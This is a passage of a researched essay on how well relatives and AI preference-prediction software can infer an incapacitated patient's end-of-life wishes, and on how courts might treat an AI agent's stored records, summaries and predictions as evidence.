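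None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy for any illness or any treatment. But if the patient had not completed a directive before the trial, discussion made surrogates feel they understood the patient better and made both patient and surrogate more comfortable.

This result is surprising because the surrogates had just read the patient's own words. They may have interpreted the document to fit a firm idea they already had of what the patient wanted, or the directives may not have covered what the researchers asked about. Either way, the result is a problem for laws under which a living will is supposed to guide relatives in situations it does not mention.

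A confident witness may be no better informed than a hesitant one. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, a study of couples, people who had discussed the end of life with their partners were more confident of making the right decision, but the discussions may not have made them more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older Swiss couples, found that more than 80 percent of people thought they knew their partner's preferences well, but between 35 and 81 percent were right, depending on the question.

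Some later trials had better results. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (2024) reports a trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which health care workers led planning discussions at some dialysis centers and other centers provided their usual care. Pairs who had the discussions agreed more often about the goals of care at the end of life. These patients were already seriously ill and depended on a machine, so they had less to imagine than healthy outpatients. Pairs who agree on a goal, such as putting comfort first, can also still disagree about a specific decision, such as whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia.

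Showing people what an illness looks like may help too. In a small study that Clayton and colleagues describe, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. But the study included only 14 pairs and gave them only three kinds of care to choose from.

Other evidence that discussion helps surrogates predict patients' wishes is weaker. In a 2022 trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement held steady or improved on all twelve questions after a doctor led a discussion, but fell on six of the twelve without one. The improvement was not statistically significant. Surveys conflict. In a study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail had nearly twice the odds of being right, but in a study of 2,750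 pairs, planning did not reduce errors. Pairs who talk about dying may differ from other pairs in other ways, so the trials deserve more weight than the surveys.

The evidence suggests that filling in a form and talking about it once does little to help a relative predict specific decisions. Structured discussion can help people who are already ill agree on goals.

### Is the document better than the relative?

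A directive might be a good guide even if relatives do not learn much from it. In *Making medical decisions for an incompetent older adult*, Bravo, Sene and Arcand (2018) invited 157 people aged 70 and over to complete a directive, and 80 percent did. About three months later, they asked all 157 what they would want if they had severe dementia and then suffered one of three sudden health crises. A relative or other proxy guessed each person's answers.

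The directives matched the later answers better than the proxies did, but neither matched them very well. Agreement ranged from 43 to 83 percent across seven questions. All of these people were still capable when they gave both sets of answers, only about three months apart.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, give two reasons for ranking a patient's express instructions above anything a surrogate or a computer infers. They think such instructions are stronger evidence of what the patient would choose, and they regard a considered instruction as an exercise of self-determination. Bravo's results modestly support the first reason. The second does not depend on accuracy, since a person can be entitled to have an instruction followed even if she might have answered differently three months later.

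Patients' changing answers also limit how accurately anyone else can predict them. Suppose a person has a settled view, but her answers sometimes fail to reflect it because she is tired or reads the question differently. If each answer has an 11 percent chance of being wrong in this way, two answers to the same question will agree about 80 percent of the time (0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11). A husband who knew her settled view perfectly would still appear wrong 11 percent of the time. Patients' inconsistent answers may therefore explain some of the 32 percent error rate in the 2006 review, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

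### Projection and other errors

Many mistakes seem to come from projection, in which people attribute their own preferences to someone else. Angela Fagerlin and her colleagues tested for this in two studies by asking surrogates what they would want for themselves. One study had students predict a parent's wishes, and the other had surrogates chosen by older outpatients predict the patients' wishes. In both, the predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to those of the parent or patient.

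Projection can lead a surrogate to the right answer, because relatives often share a background and an outlook. Suppose 70 percent of patients and 70 percent of surrogates would refuse some treatment. If their preferences were unrelated, a surrogate who reported her own would be right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she and the patient were somewhat alike, she could easily reach 68 percent without knowing anything else about him. Projection does the most harm when she and the patient differ, and she may not know that they do.

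Most surrogates do not deliberately substitute their own wishes for the patient's. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that their partner's wishes should decide the matter but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of the disagreement seemed to come from different attitudes to risk. In the study of 300 pairs, surrogates with personal experience of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of being right than those without it. This may be because a vivid memory of one patient's treatment strengthens a surrogate's own opinion.

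A lawyer who suspects that a witness is projecting their own wishes onto the patient could ask what the witness would want for themselves. If a daughter would want every treatment for herself but says her mother would refuse, she is probably not projecting.

The direction of errors matters because wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it are different harms, but an accuracy figure counts them equally. Surrogates do not consistently err in one direction. In the stroke study, 43 patients would have joined a standard drug trial, and surrogates identified nine of them, but surrogates also said yes for 18 patients who would have said no. In one study that Clayton and colleagues cite, when patients and surrogates had planned less, Black surrogates tended to predict too little treatment and White surrogates too much. Surrogates of all races were more accurate when the pair had planned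 more.

The pattern is clearer for values. In several studies, relatives of people with dementia or other cognitive impairment underestimated how much the patients cared about things, including, in one study of 228 pairs, not being a burden. New York's highest court gave little weight to Mary O'Connor's remarks about being a burden because it thought nearly all older people make them. Older people may make such remarks often because they mean them more than their families realize.

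People's general attitudes to an illness can also lead them to override what the patient wrote. CU Anschutz's *How do surrogates make treatment decisions for patients with dementia* describes a national survey about hypothetical hospital patients. Respondents were more likely to say the surrogate should choose comfort care if the patient had dementia, even when the patient's directive asked for life-extending treatment. They leaned toward extending life if the patient did not have dementia, even when the directive asked for comfort. Respondents knew what the patient wanted, so predicting the patient's wishes more accurately would not have changed their answers.

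### Do people change their minds?

An accurate report of an old remark is useful only if the person still held that view. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and her colleagues found that preferences about end-of-life care were mostly stable. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people changed their preferences less often than older people without a serious illness, and people who had done some advance planning changed theirs less than those who had not. Refusals of treatment also tended to be more stable than requests for it.

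People with directives may have more consistent preferences because planning settles their views, or because people whose views are already settled are more likely to write a directive. If the second explanation is right, persuading everyone to sign a living will would not make their preferences more stable.

People's preferences can still change after a serious illness. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness. At least 80 percent were consistent about whether it was important to be comfortable, remain independent, stay out of the hospital, support those close to them or improve their quality of life. Only 61 percent (33 of 54) were consistent about whether it was important to extend their lives. The overall share who considered this important fell from 43 percent to 32 percent, then rose to 39 percent.

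The preference most relevant to deciding about a feeding tube is also the least stable. Nearly everyone wants to be comfortable, so evidence that a patient said so is reliable but gives little help in deciding on treatment.

How researchers define change also affects the results. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025) counts a patient as unstable if a preference changes even once during a study. So a man who changes his mind for a week in the hospital and then returns to his old view counts as unstable, and people interviewed more often have more chances to be counted that way. Most of the research involves older white people living at home in North America or Europe, according to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, so the rates may not apply to everyone.

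### What this means for an old remark

People change their minds, so an old remark is less informative about a person's wishes, but it is not evidence of the opposite view. The best estimate moves back toward what one would have guessed without the remark.

Suppose 70 percent of people would refuse a treatment, and a woman's careful remark makes a judge 95 percent sure that she would have refused it at the time. Suppose also that every two years 9 percent of those who would refuse change their minds, as do 21 percent of those who would accept. These rates are invented, but they keep the overall share at 70 percent. The probability that she would still refuse then falls as follows:

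| Years since the remark | Probability that she would still refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 71% |

After twenty years the remark is almost no evidence of her wishes, but the judge should still think she would probably refuse, because most people would. If only 20 percent of people would refuse, the estimated chance that she would refuse would fall toward 20 percent as the remark aged, and relying on the remark would be much riskier.

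This calculation treats everyone as equally likely to change their mind, so it overstates the chance of change for some people. Joseph Fox, for example, expressed much the same view in 1976 and again in 1979. Someone who repeats a view years apart probably has steadier views than most, so the later remark deserves more weight for that reason as well as for being more recent. A single remark from a healthy 25-year-old gives no such evidence of steadiness. The *Conroy* court was therefore right to consider remoteness and consistency together. But no stability study described here followed people for anything like the nineteen years between some of O'Connor's remarks and the dispute over her care, so these studies can't show exactly how much less weight to give remarks that old.

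### Imagined illnesses and real ones

All of these experiments compare a surrogate's prediction with what a capable person says about an imaginary illness. In practice, surrogates have to work out what an incapacitated patient would choose now. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* acknowledges that researchers use hypothetical scenarios because they cannot find out what patients want while they are incapacitated.

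These experiments could underestimate or overestimate how accurate surrogates are in real decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the objection that people often cannot predict how they will feel or decide until they are in the situation. A healthy man may say he would rather die than use a wheelchair and later find that he enjoys his life in one. If his wife predicts that he would adapt, the experiment counts her answer as wrong because it differs from his, although she may understand him better than he does. But a surrogate making a real decision is frightened, tired and perhaps arguing with her children, and may do worse than she would in an experiment.

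Only patients who recover could say whether the surrogate chose well. Asking them would reveal some of the cases where a surrogate wrongly continued treatment but almost none where a surrogate wrongly stopped it, because patients who die after treatment stops cannot be asked. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar point about children, for whom only decisions that lead to survival can produce evidence of what the child would have thought as an adult.

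A surrogate who knows what the patient would choose may still decide otherwise, out of concern for the patient's well-being. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* examined attitudes to software that predicts a patient's choices. Five of 26 experienced surrogates would not use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

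### Patients who want their family to decide anyway

If the aim is to make the choice the patient would have made, an error rate of about a third is bad. But some patients care more about who decides than about the choice itself. A woman may trust her husband, or want to spare him the guilt of going against his own judgment. If she most wanted him to decide, a choice that differs from her questionnaire answers does not go against her wishes.

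A large share of heart failure patients seem to prefer leaving decisions to a surrogate, but estimates vary too widely to give a precise figure. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) combined four studies and found that 54 percent of patients preferred to have a surrogate decide for them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 17 to 90 percent. Without one study that had reported only 2 percent, the estimate rose to 71 percent, with an interval from 52 to 91 percent.

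This is a good reason to honor appointments like Hilda Peter's, which gave Eberhard Johanning complete authority over her medical care. It justifies his authority even if he could predict her answers no better than anyone else. It is a much weaker reason to defer to a husband who becomes surrogate only because a statute lists spouses first, since the patient may never have wanted him to decide.

Patients may also leave the decision to relatives because they assume the relatives know what they want. Some would still leave it to them after learning that surrogates are wrong about a third of the time, while others would want to write more down. Doctors could ask patients who still have capacity: "If your daughter thinks something else would be better for you, should she follow what you told us or her own judgment?" A court would then know how much the daughter's accuracy should matter.

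## Can software predict a person's wishes from their records?

Relatives wrongly predict a patient's wishes about a third of the time, and some patients have no relatives to ask. Bioethicists have therefore proposed preference predictors, software that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. One design relies on what similar people want, and another on what the patient wrote, said and did.

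### Predicting from similar people

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, describe how to build what they call a Patient Preference Predictor:

1. Researchers survey a representative sample of adults about the treatment they would want if they became incapacitated.
2. Statisticians work out how the answers vary with people's characteristics, such as age, education and religion.
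3. When a patient loses capacity, a clinician enters her characteristics and medical situation, and the software estimates which option she would most likely prefer.

The survey would have 110 to 130 questions. About 83 concern the respondents themselves, including their mood, political views and any time they have spent in intensive care. Six ask about general goals, such as whether to prolong life even at reduced quality. The rest describe medical situations by how impaired the person's thinking already is, how burdensome the treatment would be, what condition it would leave them in, and how likely and lasting that condition is. Respondents don't need to know the differences between feeding tubes to answer these questions, which avoids a problem that Mary O'Connor's daughters faced in New York.

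Rid and Wendler leave the choice of statistical method open, but a simple version could work with odds. Suppose 70 percent of respondents would refuse treatment in some situation, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that the odds of refusing are 1.2 times as high among people of the patient's age, and half as high among people as religious as she is. The software multiplies:

(7 / 3) × 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.4, or odds of 1.4 to 1, which is about 58 percent

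Rid and Wendler would use the predictor only when it is unclear both what the patient wanted and which treatment is best for her. According to Funer and Hempeler, they considered three roles for it: an aid to discussion, a default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a stronger default that only compelling reasons can override. Under the stronger default, the decision would rest almost entirely on survey results.

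### Adapting a language model to one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case much like Terri Schiavo's. A married 26-year-old woman is in a vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse tube feeding. Earp and his colleagues want software that could detect if this woman, unlike most, would accept it.

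They would start with a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They would then adapt it to the patient:

1. With her permission, or failing that her surrogate's, someone collects text by or about her. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records, transcripts of talks with her doctor and answers to questionnaires about treatment.
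2. Engineers fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training on this text. Its predictions shift toward what she would write. They can run the model through her medical records more often than her shopping history, so that the records influence it more.
3. Someone describes the medical situation to the model and asks what she would choose, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

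Earp and colleagues call the result a "digital psychological twin". They also suggest collecting better data while people are still capable, for example through an app that makes them choose between a longer life and less pain. If a patient has left too little text, relatives could answer questions about her.

The proposal works only if a model trained to continue a person's sentences can also predict her medical decisions, which is a different task. A model could reproduce her jokes and punctuation without having learned anything about her attitude to feeding tubes.

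### What researchers have built and tested

As of late 2026, nobody had shown that the personalized design works for treatment decisions. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were still working on a detailed prototype and had not formally tested one. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, found no such system in clinical use. Researchers have tested simpler population predictors on hypothetical decisions.

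The earliest method used no information about the individual patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler used opinion polls to create a rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she will refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates, who knew the patient, were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures are well above the usual 68 percent for surrogates, probably because the comparison kept mostly familiar situations, such as coma, in which wishes are easier to predict.

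Starke, Jox and colleagues built the first predictor to use machine learning, in which software finds the patterns in the data itself. According to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

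- a simple one that used demographic data
- a clinical one that used data likely to be in medical records
- a personalized one that added richer information about individual preferences

All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, averaged over five rounds in which the researchers trained a model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. How good this is depends on how people answered. If 65 percent wanted CPR, software that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 percent of the time.

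The personal information may not have helped much. According to an episode of the podcast Code & Cure that appears to be about this study, age and sex predicted people's choices better than their values or medical history did. If so, this is a problem for Earp and colleagues, who call the study an early success for a design like theirs and expect individual data to raise accuracy further. But the personal data came from a general survey, and a model given a patient's own remarks about CPR might well do better.

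Other researchers have asked language models to predict treatment choices from a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, each of 50 simulated cancer patients answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes a similar experiment on kidney transplants with 605 simulated patients. GPT-4 received one, three or five of a patient's choices and predicted another. Both teams based their simulated patients on real patients' answers.

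These experiments can show whether a model learns how someone trades survival against cost. They are poor evidence about the personalized predictor, because predicting a choice from 28 similar choices is far easier than predicting it from emails. The simulated kidney patients also came from a statistical formula, so their choices were probably more regular than those of real people.

### How well can a model imitate a particular person?

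In a study outside medicine, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it predict that person's answers to survey questions. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model reproduced participants' answers about 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

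Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical version of the model with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85 percent is adjusted for how consistently people answered the same questions two weeks apart. Participants repeated about 81 percent of their own answers, and the model matched about 69 percent, which is 85 percent of 81. The surrogates' 68 percent is not adjusted this way, so it should be compared with the model's 69 percent. This comparison is still loose, because the questions were quite different.

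The interviews made the model more accurate. When Park's team gave it only demographic details, it scored about 71 percent on the same relative scale, matching roughly 58 percent of answers instead of the 69 percent it matched with the interviews. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn about a person as an individual.

Park's study is weaker evidence that a model trained on someone's old emails could predict their wishes. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that Park's team did not fine-tune a model but gave it the whole interview transcript each time, which would be hard to do with years of correspondence. She expects fine-tuning to be less accurate, which is plausible but untested. The interviewers also asked people what they thought, while most emails are about something else.

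### The agent that people agreed with

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for decisions about CPR. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 trained an AI agent to speak for them and agreed with 86.7 percent of its recommendations. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not fine-tune this model either, but inserted each participant's answers into its instructions.

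Participants first told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each scenario they went through the same steps:

1. The participant decided whether to have CPR and recorded the decision.
2. The participant read the agent's recommendation, along with an explanation that connected it to their own values.
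3. The participant said whether they agreed with the recommendation.

The 86.7 percent comes from the last step, where participants accepted 65 of 75 recommendations. In nine of those 65 cases, they had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation. The agent matched their original decision in only 56 of the 75 cases, or about 75 percent.

Even 75 percent accuracy is weak evidence that the agent had learned what made each person different. Based on the participants' recorded decisions, someone who always predicted the group's most common choice in each scenario would have been right 53 times, or about 71 percent of the time. That rule relies on hindsight, but a difference of three decisions among fifteen people could easily be chance.

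In 19 cases, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had chosen, and in nearly half of them the participant ended up agreeing with it. Some may have learned something from the explanation. One woman said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Others may have deferred to a fluent argument built from their own stated values. A capable person can change her mind, but an incapacitated patient cannot read the recommendation and object. The relevant figure for her is therefore how often the agent's recommendation matches the choice a person made before seeing it.

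The results so far are as follows:

| Test | What the software used | Real people's answers it matched |
|---|---|---|
| *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* | A rule based on polls | 78.5%, in fairly easy scenarios |
| Starke and colleagues | Survey data on 1,811 people | Up to 70.6%, for CPR |
| Park and colleagues | A two-hour interview with each person | About 69%, for social attitudes |
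| Sim and colleagues | Stated values and the previous round's answers | About 75%, for CPR |

### An 80 percent prediction and an 80 percent witness

*Conroy*'s subjective test concerns what "the particular patient" would have chosen, so a prediction based on other people cannot satisfy it, however accurate it is. German law similarly does not let a representative infer a patient's will from what most people want. These rules can be defended even if the software is right as often as a witness would be, because the two make different mistakes.

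Suppose 100 patients share the same age, sex, religion and illness, and a good survey shows that 80 of them would refuse treatment. The software predicts refusal for all 100 and is right 80 times. Now suppose that each patient instead has a friend who reports her wishes, and that these friends are right 80 percent of the time, both about patients who would refuse and about patients who would accept. They are also right 80 times in total:

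| | Right about the 80 who would refuse | Right about the 20 who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 80 | 0 |
| Friends | 64 | 16 |

The software would predict the same thing whatever a patient wanted, whereas a friend's report would probably have been different if her wishes had been different. The software is therefore wrong about every patient who differs from the majority, and those patients most need a court to look at them individually.

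The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If doctors followed the software, they would wrongly stop treatment for 20 people. If they followed the friends, they would wrongly stop it for four people and wrongly continue it for 16. If wrongly stopping treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the software's mistakes do 60 units of harm and the friends' mistakes do 28.

A judge who has both the survey and a friend's report should use them together. The survey gives odds of 4 to 1 that a patient would refuse, and a friend of this reliability multiplies or divides those odds by four. If the friend reports that the patient would refuse, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent, and if the friend reports that the patient would accept, they fall to even. The survey is a reasonable starting point, but only the friend's report can show that this patient is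 an exception.

"An 80 percent credible witness" can also mean that a judge who has heard the witness is 80 percent sure of what the patient wanted. The judge can still learn more by asking when the conversation happened, what the patient said and who else was there. The answers might raise the probability to 95 percent or lower it to 40. Asking how the researchers ran the survey might improve the estimate for people like the patient, but it wouldn't add any information about this patient in particular.

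Defenders of population predictors reasonably argue that, for patients who have no witness to their wishes, a prediction that is right 80 percent of the time is better than a stranger's guess, and that relatives often rely on what most people want too. In *Quinlan*, the New Jersey court also appealed to what the overwhelming majority would choose. But a hospital that uses such a prediction should describe it as an estimate for people like the patient, not as her wish. In New Jersey, the prediction probably couldn't even serve as the "trustworthy evidence" required by *Conroy*'s limited-objective test, because that evidence must indicate that the patient herself would have refused treatment.

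If a woman signs a form requesting a predictor, using it carries out her wish about how others should decide, much as honoring Hilda Peter's power of attorney did. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2 percent would not. This result does not justify using a predictor for a patient who never asked for one, because that would treat what most people want as evidence of what that patient wanted.

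### Predictions without the person's reasons

Another objection is that software can predict that a patient would refuse treatment without understanding why. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to understand the patient's reasons either. If a patient told her brother last month that she would refuse a ventilator, he can report it without knowing why. This is a good answer when the patient has stated her wishes, but a prediction is an inference. Without knowing what the inference is based on, nobody can check whether it still applies if her condition turns out differently than expected.

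Earp and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that a language model can supply reasons for people to check. They imagine one that cites an email of June 6, 1990, in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. This would be useful mostly because the model had found the email, which the family could then read and judge for themselves. But a language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

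Drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, Funer and Hempeler regard a considered instruction as an act of self-determination. On this view, even a 95 percent accurate prediction lacks the patient's own decision, which a directive expresses.

One response is to use the predictor while the person still has capacity. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested that it could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve. This would turn a prediction into the person's own decision, and it might help people who find the forms daunting. But participants in Sim's study accepted nearly half of the recommendations that contradicted what they had just chosen. A draft could change people's wishes as well as record them, so it would be safer to ask for their answers before showing them the draft.

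It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say the target is treatment consistent with a patient's deeper values, which is not always the choice she would make. For example, they would not withhold an intravenous drug just because a morbid fear of needles had made her refuse it in the past. That seems humane, but someone has to decide which fears to ignore. Most of the evidence about Claire Conroy concerned her fear and avoidance of doctors. Software designed to exclude this fear as irrational would have had little other evidence to use, while software that included it might have predicted that she would refuse the feeding tube. Researchers also cannot measure accuracy just by comparing predictions with people's answers if some of those answers are assumed to be mistaken.

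### What the records leave out

A person's digital records are an unrepresentative sample of her life. Many people post only what they want others to see, and someone who writes cheerfully about her illness may be reassuring her friends. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than face to face, and that people may also write what sounds respectable in an advance directive. They would let patients exclude any source and prefer interviews and questionnaires to social media.

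These precautions are reasonable, but they don't supply information missing from the records. A man may write thousands of emails about work but discuss dying only with his wife. His emails would give a model almost no evidence of his wishes about dying. Software can also present outdated values from old records as current ones, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error.

Another problem is that medical records show the care people received, which may not be the care they wanted. Ahmad cites American research in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to attempt CPR. Part of the difference may reflect what patients want, and part may come from mistrust of hospitals or poor communication. Software trained on these orders would reproduce the difference without distinguishing between these causes. If its designers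 made it predict refusal of CPR equally often for every group, its predictions could ignore real differences in values.

Surveys avoid some of this because they ask people directly, but predictions based on them can still be less accurate for a small group. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 80 percent of a majority of 950 would refuse CPR, but only 30 percent of a minority of 50 would. Software that predicts refusal for everyone is right about 775 patients overall but only 15 of the 50 in the minority. If it can use group membership, it predicts acceptance for the whole minority and is right about 35 of them. It is then wrong about the 15 who would refuse, and two patients who differ only in their race would get opposite predictions.

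Ahmad proposes penalizing software more heavily for wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation, because that mistake can be fatal. This follows the same logic as a high standard of proof, and it would protect minorities who want more treatment than average. He would also let families and clinicians challenge a prediction and have people review it.

Most surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea of a predictor, but a recurring concern was that it might be biased against minority groups or used to deny expensive care. One of Sim's participants said that trust would depend on who ran the software and what conflicts of interest they had. A hospital that saves money when treatment stops has a conflict much like that of a relative who stands to inherit. A court could question the relative, but to examine the hospital's predictor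 properly, it would need access to the software and its test results.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani argues that a personalized predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful, depending on the patient's records. If they contain clear evidence of her wishes, people can read that evidence themselves. Without such evidence, the model relies on patterns it learned from other people's writing.

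She gives the example of a patient who often orders Chinese food and watches horror films. If people with those habits tended to refuse life support, a model might predict that this patient would too. The prediction would use the patient's own data but would still be a statistical guess based on other people. It might also be more misleading than a survey, because the model could deliver it in the patient's own style, and her family could not tell whether it came from something she had said about life support or from her taste in films.

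Marchegiani also objects that fine-tuning discards context. The model treats a remark made as a joke, in anger or twenty years ago like any other text. Engineers could add dates and recipients to the training text, but the family would still see only the model's answer. Without the remark itself, the family could not ask, as courts do, how remote, thoughtful and specific it was.

Her argument is strong at both extremes but less so in between. Many patients leave dozens of weak clues, such as a complaint about a hospital stay, a donation to a hospice, or a message about an aunt's last months, none of which is decisive alone. Relatives rarely have time to read ten years of messages, so a model might combine these clues better than they could. Researchers could test this on people who can still answer for themselves, by checking whether the model predicts their answers better than both a demographic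 prediction and a relative who has read the most relevant messages. Until a model passes a test like that, its advantage in these cases is only a possibility.

Marchegiani proposes using AI to search the records instead. Her Patient Preference Retriever would convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It would compare these with a description of the medical decision and pick out the closest matches. The family and doctors would then see the patient's exact words, with the date, source and context, sorted into passages for and against the treatment.

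Software that retrieves a patient's own statements is the better design when the records contain relevant ones, because people can question what it finds. When there are none, it gives no answer, which is less misleading than a confident guess. But a search can miss a passage in which the patient changed her mind, and sorting passages into "for" and "against" already involves interpreting them. If she once wrote "I could never live like that" to a cousin, the software could show the family the whole conversation, but they would still have to work out what she meant by "that".

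## What records should count when an AI agent says what its principal wanted?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that acts for someone by answering email, paying bills or booking appointments. The person it acts for is its principal. After several years an agent may hold more of a woman's words than any relative remembers. If she loses capacity, her family may ask it what she would have wanted, and its answer can draw on three kinds of material:

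- *The original record*: her conversation history, meaning the stored word-for-word exchanges, and the log of what the agent did for her.
- *A summary*: what the software wrote about that record, such as a stored "memory" that reads "wants to downsize".
- *A prediction*: an estimate of what she would choose, such as "80 percent likely to sell".

An AI agent can say "She wanted to sell the house" based on a record of what she typed, a summary written by software, or a prediction. Her family can read the record themselves, but a summary leaves them relying on the software to have understood her. If the claim is a prediction, she may never have said anything like it.

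### How assistants store and retrieve conversations

A language model does not remember earlier conversations by itself. Whenever a user sends a message, the software around the model puts together a block of text, and the model answers from that text and its training. The block usually includes the recent conversation. Products differ in how they add older material, but most use some mix of these methods:

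1. The software searches the stored history for passages that resemble the current question.
2. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces the older part with a summary.
3. The model writes short notes about the user, and the software shows it those notes in later conversations.

Suppose a woman types to her AI agent, "Clearing out Dad's place took a year, so maybe I should downsize, but I'd miss the garden." The agent might save this as "wants to downsize", which leaves out her doubt, her reason and perhaps the date. A court would ask about all three. If she writes a month later that she has decided to stay, the software may replace the note, add a second one or do nothing.

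A search has a different bias. Someone who searches for "sell the house" will find the evenings when she talked about selling, but may miss a message about planting fruit trees that would not bear for five years, which is better evidence of her plans.

The agent in the CPR study by Sim and colleagues used only each participant's most recent round of answers. Nine of the fifteen participants changed at least one stated preference between rounds. The researchers kept a full log, but the agent's material did not show whether a participant had held a view throughout or had just adopted it.

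Deletion can be one-sided too. A user may delete an embarrassing conversation, a provider may erase old ones on a schedule, and a relative who has the user's phone may remove whatever does not suit him. Nobody can check a saved note against a conversation that no longer exists. Deleted text sometimes survives, though. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat output that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended later that year.

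### Getting a conversation into court

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a chat log needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party says it is. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

A provider can certify that its system produced the log, but not who was typing. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from the company. The federal appeals court held that the certificate could show only that messages had passed between particular accounts at particular times. It still allowed the chats because other evidence, including testimony from people who had exchanged messages with the defendant, tied him to the account. The same reasoning should apply to conversations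 with an AI assistant, although they have no human recipient who could testify.

The hearsay rule usually allows the principal's own words, as it does a remark to a friend, because they express her state of mind. The agent's summary is harder to classify. Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A judge may therefore have no hearsay ground for excluding a summary such as "wants to downsize", even though it is less reliable than the message it summarizes.

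Other federal rules normally require a party who wants to prove what a document says to produce the original, unless it no longer exists and that party did not destroy it in bad faith. A party may summarize records that are too long to examine in court, but must let the other side inspect them. If one side reads out part of a conversation, the other can bring in any other part that the court should in fairness consider at the same time. A son who offers the note as proof of what his mother typed would therefore have to produce the conversation or explain why he can't.

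State courts hear most disputes about incapacitated people, and they have their own evidence rules, although many states model theirs on the federal ones.

### Proposed Rule 707

A prediction resembles an expert's opinion, but there is no expert to question. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which is not law, would deal with this problem.

The committee's May 2026 redraft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, what it deletes, and whether others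 can reproduce or audit its output.

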